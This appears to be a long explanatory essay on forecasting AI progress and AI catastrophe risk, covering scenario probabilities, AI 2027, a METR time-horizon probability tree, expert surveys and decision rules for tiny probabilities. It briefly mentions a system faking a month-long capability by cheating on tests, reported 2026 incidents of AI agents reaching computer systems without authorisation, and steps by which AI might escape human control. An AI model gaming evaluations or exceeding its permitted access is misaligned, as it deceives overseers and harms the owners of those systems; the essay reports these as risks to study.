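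Researchers developed a later scenario, RCP8.5, as a high-emissions case, but scientific and popular writing widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and recommended giving emission scenarios best-estimate probabilities. Critics replied that a single set of probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly corrections if the world developed differently.

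Users can easily stop calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", but they still won't know how likely it is. The IPCC had already suggested dropping the term, and Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the blog RealClimate, was happy to do so but thought it "not very substantive".

The precedent supports Schneider, although many readers took an extreme case as the default, which is worse than weighting every case equally. Readers could make a similar mistake in the opposite direction with the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario, because its name suggests that the current trend continues. Its seven-month doubling time is much longer than the recent one.

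Another good argument against probabilities is that the outcome depends on what people decide to do. A government that reads a forecast of rapid job losses may act to prevent them. Forecasters can address this by stating their policy assumptions, as the AI Futures Project does when it gives dates that hold only if developers do not deliberately slow down. Near-term AI forecasts can also be tested much sooner than emission scenarios for 2100, so poor probabilities should be easier to expose.

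#### One set with probabilities

The appliedAI Institute gives a 5% chance that AI progress plateaus over the 36 months from August 2026, 50% that it continues at its recent pace and 45% that it accelerates. To reach these figures, its staff follow signals in four areas: new AI designs, agents, research automation and robotics. AI systems collect and summarise the signals, and human experts review the results.

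The institute then uses the probabilities to sort 33 proposed measures for European governments. It recommends 20 of them whatever happens, eight if AI progress continues or accelerates (95% probability), and five only if it accelerates (45%). A reader who rejects these probabilities can therefore still accept the first 20.

The figures are hard to check because the institute publishes no calculation that leads from its signals to 45% rather than, say, 30%. Its case for acceleration rests partly on the timelines of AI company leaders, who benefit if investors believe them. It supports the 5% for stagnation partly by claiming that no serious AI researcher predicts it. Some of the OECD's experts considered a halt plausible, which is weaker than predicting one but makes 5% look a little low.

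Among other triggers, the institute would raise its probability of acceleration if several AI companies reported that AI writes most of their research code. The same page cites a press report that AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so readers cannot tell whether the 45% already accounts for this. A trigger should be an event that has not happened yet, with a date and a rule for how much the probability will change.

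These faults are in one set of probabilities, and readers can see them because the institute published its numbers and reasons. Probabilities are less misleading when forecasters also show how much the numbers would change under other reasonable assumptions.

### Why a detailed story persuades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a single detailed story, one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

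In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note saying that 2027 had been its writers' most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title as the date by which the writers thought it would probably arrive. The median is later than the most likely year because superhuman AI might take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive in the past. Suppose the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not reach 50% until 2030.

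Added detail lowers a story's probability quickly. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

0.9^10 = 35%

At 80% per step it would be 11%. Yet detail makes a story more convincing because it explains how one event leads to another. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break, and another judged the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, but an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break alone, because every case of the first is also a case of the second.

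Careless use of the calculation can understate a story's probability. Steps with a common cause tend to happen together, so later steps can be almost certain once the first few have happened. Many details also don't affect the conclusion, and the calculation can leave them out. One example is the name of OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*. A forecaster should ask which steps the conclusion depends on and how many other routes lead to the same result.

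Kokotajlo and colleagues defend detail by arguing that working out a whole story reveals questions and connections the writers had missed. Concrete predictions also let others judge years later who was right. This defence is strong, since two of the writers have already graded *AI 2027* against events. CFG's "Plateau" can also be shown wrong, because it has progress levelling off by late 2026, and METR's November measurements contradict that. But a dated number can be checked against events without a story, as the check of the OECD's four scenarios shows.

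*AI 2027* is useful for rehearsing decisions and for noticing early when events depart from it. A planner who needs a date should use a probability distribution, such as those from the timelines models published with the scenario.

### A probability tree for the month-long task

For the running example, three uncertainties have large effects on the answer:

- Compute at the leading developers may keep growing at about its recent rate, or slow down as TrendForce's figures for 2027 and 2028 imply.
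- AI's help with research may double the growth of the time horizon from January 2027, or have no extra effect.
- If a system can do month-long tasks in time, METR or another group may or may not be able to show it.

The first two give four branches. **All the probabilities are illustrative.** The dates use the 4.2-month doubling time and METR's measurement from May 2026.

| Compute | AI's help with research | Probability of the branch | Date on the trend | Chance of the ability by the end of 2028 |
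|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Doubles the pace | 60% × 30% = 18% | September 2027 | 90% |
| Keeps growing | No extra effect | 60% × 70% = 42% | May 2028 | 70% |
| Slows | Doubles the pace | 40% × 20% = 8% | December 2027 | 80% |
| Slows | No extra effect | 40% × 80% = 32% | April 2029 | 45% |

Compute gets a 60% chance of keeping up because contracts already cover most of 2027 and the leading developers have been taking a growing share of chips. A doubled pace is less likely if compute growth slows, since AI researchers need chips for their experiments.

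The last column allows for error in the trend. The second branch uses the starting probability of 71%, rounded down. The fourth branch needs a pace of about 1.1. Two of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey exceeded that pace, so the same rule gives 43%. The figures for the other two branches are judgments.

Multiplying along each branch and adding the results gives the probability that a system will have the ability:

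(0.18 × 0.90) + (0.42 × 0.70) + (0.08 × 0.80) + (0.32 × 0.45) = 66%

A yes also requires a measurement by the middle of 2029. METR has already built longer tasks, but month-long ones are very expensive to time, so the tree gives a 70% chance that someone measures the ability if it exists:

66% × 70% = 46%

The tree omits the combination in which testers find a month-long horizon in a system that does not have one. A system could produce that result by cheating, but careful testers should catch the cheating.

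In this illustrative forecast, there is a 66% chance that AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2028, and a 46% chance that a measurement will have confirmed this by then. The chance that AI has this ability reaches 50% around May 2028. A forecaster who trusts the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November would raise both end-of-2028 probabilities.

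Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption | Range tried | Probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that compute slows | 60% to 20% | 43% to 50% |
| Chance that AI's help doubles the pace, in both compute cases | 0% to 50% | 42% to 51% |
| Chance that someone measures the ability | 50% to 90% | 33% to 60% |

Uncertainty about testing is the least dramatic but has the largest effect on this forecast. Disagreement about testing may separate people's estimates by 27 percentage points even when they agree about AI, compared with only nine points for disagreement about a software-only singularity.

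Three signs would justify changing the forecast before the deadline:

1. **METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2027.** The middle trend gives about 80 hours, only one doubling short of the target, and a result near that would raise the chance of the ability to around 90%. A result near 30 hours would mean that growth had halved during the year, and the ability would probably come too late.
2. **Cloud companies' spending plans for 2028.** TrendForce expects growth of about 14%. Suppose the companies announce much more, and that this is three times as likely if compute keeps growing as if it slows. The odds that compute keeps growing rise from 60:40 to 180:40, or 82%, but the probability of a yes rises only from 46% to 50%.
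3. **A set of month-long test tasks.** If METR or another group has at least 20 of them ready by the end of 2027, with reliable estimates of how long people take, the chance of a measurement might rise to 90% and the probability of a yes to 60%. If nobody has begun building such a set by then, 30% would be a better estimate for the measurement, and a yes would have a chance of only about 20%.

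## Estimating the probability of an extreme case

The forecast for month-long software tasks is based on years of measurements of shorter ones. No comparable record exists for a catastrophe caused by AI, because none has happened. Forecasters can still estimate its probability by measuring how quickly the abilities it requires are developing, looking for smaller events of the same kind, and examining each step of the argument that it will happen. But the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and there are no earlier cases to check it against.

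### Three kinds of extreme case

People often conflate three kinds of event when they argue about extreme AI scenarios. A *fast continuation* means measured trends continue at their recent rate for several more years. A *break in the trend* means progress departs sharply from that rate, for instance because AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. A *catastrophe* is enormous harm, such as the deaths of a large share of humanity, and could follow from either of the other two.

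A fast continuation of the trend can be quite probable even if its results sound fantastic. If the doubling time stays at 4.2 months, AI would reach month-long software tasks in May 2028 and tasks of about 14 working years by the end of 2030. This is a projection, but it needs no new mechanism, and the illustrative probability tree gave a 66% chance that AI will reach month-long tasks by the end of 2028.

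A break is harder to estimate because data from before it cannot show how large it will be. In the same tree, the probability that AI's help with research doubles the pace from 2027 is 26%. Self-sustaining feedback would involve at least that much acceleration, so a forecaster who accepts this estimate should give it a probability below 26% over the same period.

A catastrophe needs a further estimate, the chance of disaster *given* each kind of progress. Suppose a forecaster holds the following illustrative views:

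| Course of AI progress | Probability | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the trend | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Fast continuation | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Break in the trend | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| **Total** | | | **1.55%** |

If new evidence rules out slower progress and the forecaster moves the 25% assigned to it to fast continuation, the total rises only to 1.75%. If the forecaster instead doubles the figures in the third column, the total doubles to 3.1%. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly therefore does not by itself show that a catastrophe is likely, and someone can accept the trends while doubting that a catastrophe will happen.

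### Reference classes and chains of steps

A forecaster usually starts from a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. Car insurers, for example, have data on millions of drivers. Even for asteroid strikes, which could end civilisation, researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones.

People have proposed reference classes for AI catastrophe, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Extrapolating from the deaths that AI has already caused does not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk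 estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology and not the future systems that people worry about.

The choice of reference class also largely determines the estimate. Comparing AI with earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, gives a probability near zero, while comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species gives a high one. Arguing over which comparison fits therefore repeats the original dispute about how likely the extreme case is.

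Another method breaks the catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The steps might be that developers build AI that could take control, they give it wide access, it pursues aims they did not intend, safeguards fail, and so on. This method shows where two people disagree, but the product is very sensitive to the estimates. Six steps at 50% each give a 1.6% chance of the whole chain, while six at 70% each give 11.8%. Few people could justify choosing 50% over 70% for a step such as "safeguards fail".

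Shared doubts cause a less obvious error. Suppose a forecaster cannot decide between a dangerous world, in which each step has a 90% chance, and a safe one, in which each has a 30% chance. The average is 60% per step, and multiplying the averages gives 4.7%. The correct calculation averages the two worlds:

(0.9^6 + 0.3^6) ÷ 2 = 27%

Multiplying the steps' average probabilities makes the estimate almost six times too low here, because the steps are likely or unlikely together. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. But people may give each step of a vivid chain too high a probability, as they do with detailed stories.

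### The persuasion tournament

The remaining method is to ask people for their judgement. The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and also produced the forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad and the price of hydrogen. Superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects went through four stages of forecasting and debate. Because a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

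| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which also reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The median AI expert's estimate for extinction by AI is about eight times the median superforecaster's. The AI experts differed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more, a 48-fold spread.

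Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe once the risk of embarrassment is remote. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation, because their forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

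The format may be partly to blame. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants describe hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply. The comments also give reasons to doubt that the experts were typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Over half of the experts dropped out before the end.

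How an organiser asks for very small probabilities can affect the answers more than any of this. In a related survey of the public, people who gave odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between those two groups' estimates.

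Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers is a year newer than the tournament. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the criticism that the researchers who responded may differ from those who did not. Both sets of figures are also old by the standards of AI, and the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

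Superforecasters did worse than experts on the settled questions about AI progress, but that is not enough to decide which group to believe. Those questions test judgement about how fast AI improves, while the main disagreement seems to be over what powerful AI would do to people, which no settled question covers. The participants most and least concerned about AI differed on this but largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

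### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A very small probability raises a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

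Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million. The report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and if it does, the risk is 1%. Then:

(0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the chance of an error. If the report's estimate had been one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. Once that estimate is small enough, reducing it further barely lowers the total risk.

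A one-in-a-thousand chance of serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

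One of their examples is the fear that particle colliders might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in each gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the collider started, other researchers found a flaw. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that while the collider was running.

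*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40. The physics may support such a figure, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

More arguments help if they fail independently of one another. In the example above, suppose a second, equally reliable report reaches one in a million by an unrelated route. The chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the total risk falls from eleven in a million to 1.01 in a million. The physicists who studied black holes similarly argued that the holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably be harmless for another reason, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases.

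For most estimates, an error could mean that the true risk is lower just as easily as it could mean that it is higher. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For the figures usually given for AI, the correction is small or could go either way. Suppose an argument gives 3% and has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the risk is zero when the argument is wrong, the total is 2.7%. If the risk is 10% in that case, the total is 3.7%.

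The model-error argument is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the risk from AI is one in a million, but it does not support an estimate of 10%. It also shows that if a forecaster's argument about AI is as likely to be wrong as right, half the weight in the estimate falls on the risk if the argument is wrong, which the forecaster can only guess.

### The case against using the numbers

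Narayanan and Kapoor go further and conclude from the same uncertainty that probabilities of extinction from AI should not inform policy at all. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people can do, and that a forecaster's estimate of 3% is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain it. They consider such estimates guesses because there is no reference class or tested theory to base them on. The explanations that tournament participants gave for their forecasts are mostly speculation, for example that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

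They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot make such guesses trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better. This overstates the difficulty, because in their example the two forecasters answer different questions and most of the events are fairly likely. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. The obstacle is that nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction.

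Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A minister who calls a risk "negligible" has estimated it, but nobody can compare that estimate with those for other risks or revise it by a stated amount. Forecasters also point out that forecasts can be useful without a good reference class. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a favourable example, and wars are much more common than extinctions, but it shows that combining scattered evidence into a number can be useful.

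*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which went ahead despite engineers' warnings and ended in disaster. Like people assessing AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

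The reply succeeds against a ban on estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is a judgement about that probability. They also set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

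Their objection does show that 3% should not be treated as a measurement. An estimate of the probability of extinction from AI should be a range covering at least a factor of ten, with reasons for both ends, and should state what it assumes about prevention. A reader's comment under their essay illustrates this last point with an asteroid on course for the Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the probability of disaster is close to zero, but the deflection is still necessary.

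### "If and then"

A person can also assume that an outcome is likely without stating a probability. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) described how this happened in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Someone first says that *if* we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. They then drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing as complicit in murder. This gives the listener a duty to act before anyone has shown that the treatment is likely. Nordmann objects partly because ethical attention is scarce and such debates waste it on futures that are not credible.

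Nordmann's examples include AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that a scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as a slide from "we cannot be sure that it is impossible" to "we must take it seriously". He was equally suspicious of trend lines. Totally paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued. Nordmann objected that nobody had asked whether progress would continue.

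The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that keeping speculative cases out of ethics would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important ethical work. In her view, people should ask which questions matter most for what they value, rather than which cases are speculative. An unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, is closer to Nordmann. He accepts far-fetched examples in moral theory if the theory is meant to hold even in extreme circumstances, but finds them harder to justify in applied ethics.

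Nordmann is right about the missing step. "If AI escaped human control, it could kill everyone" may be true even if an escape is very unlikely. But a rule that excluded cases until the evidence was good would have excluded human-level AI in 2007, and many researchers now expect it before 2050. Roache's position handles that case better, provided that anyone who raises a possibility also roughly estimates its probability. Without an estimate, she can't distinguish human-level AI from the age of nanotechnological abundance that enthusiasts were predicting at the same time.

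### How evidence changes the estimate

Nordmann accepted one alarming forecast, global warming, because the public and politicians were already convinced that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. Global warming required no new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs. An AI scenario can likewise move beyond speculation, one step at a time. In 2022, the idea that research automation could cause a break in the AI trend was almost pure conjecture, but researchers can now measure part of the mechanism. Ord and colleagues suggest a related test for risk estimates. If the reasoning behind an estimate also implies a rate of smaller accidents, people can compare that rate with the observed one.

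In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached real computer systems without authorisation. The incidents show that agents can exceed the limits people set and that safeguards can fail, but not that AI could evade human control for long or cause catastrophic harm.

How far a warning of this kind should move someone depends on how much it surprised them. For a catastrophe *X* and a new event *E*, probability theory sets a ceiling:

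P(*X* after *E*) ≤ P(*X* before) ÷ P(*E* before)

Suppose a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 0.01% chance and a warning event a 1% chance. If the warning event happens, the sceptic's estimate of the catastrophe can rise at most a hundredfold, to 1%. A worried forecaster who gave the catastrophe a 10% chance and the warning event an 80% chance can raise their estimate to at most 12.5%. The estimates reach these maximums only if the catastrophe could not happen without the warning event, and most warnings are weaker evidence than that.

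## Deciding how much weight an extreme case should get

A government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4% or 3% still has to decide what to do about it. The standard rule is to compare the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent on average. People who disagree widely about a risk can often agree on a policy under this rule. But if the possible loss is enormous, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it can outweigh everything else, and economists and philosophers disagree about what to do then.

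### Expected loss and the break-even probability

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 1% chance of losing $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, is an expected loss of $1 trillion. A measure pays if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The probability at which the two are equal is:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (loss × share of the risk it removes)

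Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss:

$10 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.1) = 0.1%

The measure pays if the risk is above 0.1%. Nobody has to know the exact risk, only which side of the line it is on. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the persuasion tournament, at 0.38% and 3% for extinction by AI, would both buy this measure, so they have no practical reason to settle their disagreement first. If the measure cost $200 billion, the break-even probability would be 2% and their disagreement would decide the matter. (The tournament's figures are only a rough guide here. They cover most of a century, which makes them too high for a measure that works for a few years, but they leave out disasters short of extinction that could also cost $100 trillion.)

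When some estimates of a risk justify a measure and others don't, better evidence can be worth a great deal. Suppose a minister thinks two estimates are equally likely to be right. The $200 billion measure gains $100 billion on average if the risk is 3% and loses $162 billion if it is 0.38%, so the minister should refuse it. But if research could show which estimate was right, the minister would buy the measure only if the risk was 3%. The research would be worth up to $50 billion, because it would give the minister a 50% chance of gaining $100 billion.

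Someone who can't choose between two probability estimates should act on their average. For estimates of 3% and 0.03%, that is about 1.5%, not 0.3%, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. A high estimate therefore strongly affects the decision even if the person only half believes it.

It is often harder to estimate what share of a risk a measure would remove than to estimate the risk itself. If the $10 billion measure removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government can learn from a forecast that an event has a 20% chance and still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how the probability would differ under different policies, which would provide an estimate of the share of the risk each policy removes.

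### When tiny probabilities decide everything

The break-even probability falls as the loss grows. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the $10 billion measure would break even at a probability of one in a million. Anyone who can imagine a large enough loss can therefore justify almost any measure.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a story about Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days against the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

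One reply is that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Pascal tries this early in the story, when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres to repay him with. The mugger claims magical powers to get around this objection, since a magician could presumably deliver any amount. Another reply is that an equally unlikely stranger might reward Pascal for *keeping* his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the problem harder to dismiss by replacing the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic estimates of the tiny probability that everyday actions will affect it.

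Estimates of AI risk are usually far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments, but the case for a safety measure depends on the chance that it prevents a catastrophe. If the risk is 1% and a government programme removes a tenth of it, that chance is one in a thousand, which is ordinary for public safety. If a donor removes a billionth of the same risk, the chance is one in 100 billion. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities is therefore much stronger against some personal choices than against national policy.

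#### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman found in 2009 that a similar problem can arise in climate policy without any mugger. The expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely. These losses add $100 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion and so on to the expected loss, for a total of about $111 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $100 billion and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

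Weitzman argued that limited data make the tail fat, because scientists are unsure both how much the planet will warm and how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He also assumed that the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. Together, the fat tail and this assumption make the expected loss infinite, which would imply that society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid it. Weitzman did not recommend that, and concluded that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst caps the worst loss, a choice for which the data provide almost no basis.

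William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about people's aversion to risk. Capping the loss makes the sum finite. In the example above, a cap of $10 quadrillion leaves five steps and an expected loss of $500 billion, and raising the cap a hundredfold adds only $200 billion. But if each tenfold larger loss were one-fifth as likely instead of one-tenth, each step would contribute twice as much as the one before, and the highest step would make up more than half of the total. Weitzman's warning therefore still applies to AI, because nobody has data on how quickly the probabilities fall as losses grow.

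#### Following the numbers anyway

Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of something good enough can be better than a sure benefit. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either be certain of preventing one death from malaria or fund speculative physics with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that funding the physics is better, however small the chance.

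His arguments do not assume that people should maximise expected value. In one of them, a person who can save one life for certain trades this for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives, which seems a good trade. Each later trade again cuts the chance by one part in a million and multiplies the number of lives enormously. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain, but after about 14 million trades the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.

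Most people object that this conclusion is absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the intuition, but they do not show that every trade is an improvement. Wilkinson concedes that a critic could reject one of the trades without giving up much, and he considers his later arguments stronger.

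A better objection to following expected value without limit is that it can leave people dissatisfied with every possible result. Consider a gamble that saves 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. But the gamble always saves a finite number, so whatever the result, a person who maximises expected value would give it up for another try, and would pay a fee to do so.

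#### Ignoring very small probabilities

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended a similar rule. Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions to expect such unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson answers that a much larger group of people makes moral decisions, and that their gambles would average out. But he also considers gambles with a one in 10^100 chance of success, which would almost certainly never succeed in all of human history. His only reply is that the universe may contain infinitely many other decision-makers.

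The main objection to a cut-off is that small risks add up. Suppose everyone may ignore risks below one in 10,000, and 10,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-20,000 chance of disaster. Every laboratory may ignore its own risk, but the chance of at least one disaster is 39%. A forecaster could also end up ignoring a 1% risk by dividing it into 1,000 routes. Adding up the routes before applying the cut-off solves the forecaster's problem but not the problem with the laboratories.

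Other theorists, including many economists, put a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have, which also limits how much value a mugger can promise. Wilkinson objects, adapting an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that extra good lives would then count for less the more good lives there had already been, so a person choosing between charities today might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

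All of these rules have some strange results, but they are not necessarily equally bad. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the objections apply only to cruder ways of limiting the weight of tiny probabilities, and that others are just as much of a problem for views like Wilkinson's. Tarsney (2026) thinks reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, although he rejects the most sweeping versions of both positions.

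AI policy can mostly proceed without settling this dispute. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. The $10 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk would then be worth its cost if the risk were above one in 80,000. Nearly everyone in the tournament's debate over AI could justify it without assigning any value to future generations, provided they agreed that it removes a tenth of the risk.

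### Rules that do not need an agreed probability

People who distrust the probabilities can plan for the worst case instead. Broad versions of the precautionary principle call for restricting an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, because restrictions carry risks too. The principle therefore gives clear advice only to people who ignore either the risks of the activity or the risks of restricting it. For example, banning an AI system that might be dangerous could block a medicine it would have helped discover.

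Sunstein accepts a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, as long as this does not mean giving up too much. This limit is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much is too much to give up and which worst cases are credible enough to count. Without a test of credibility, a made-up threat could determine the choice just by being bad enough, as in Pascal's mugging.

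Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well in many futures. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and record its *regret*, the difference between its result and that of the best policy for that future. They then look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, revise the policy to handle those conditions, and test it again. The decision-maker has to judge probabilities only at the end, and only for the conditions that still cause failure.

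This makes better use of limited knowledge than an argument over one number, but the result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they include one in which only an immediate halt to AI training prevents extinction, every less restrictive policy has enormous regret in that future, whereas a halt looks wasteful if they leave it out. Deciding which futures to include therefore reopens part of the dispute about probability.

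#### Resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis of AI risk partly because the probabilities have a weak basis, but also because nobody can reliably estimate what society gives up by restricting AI and because people value outcomes differently.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They divide resilience measures into four groups:

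- protecting democratic institutions, such as a free press, from shocks of any kind
- building the capacity to respond, for example with technical experts in government and transparency rules for developers
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who use AI to find security flaws
- spreading access to AI and control over it, for example through openly released models and several competing regulators

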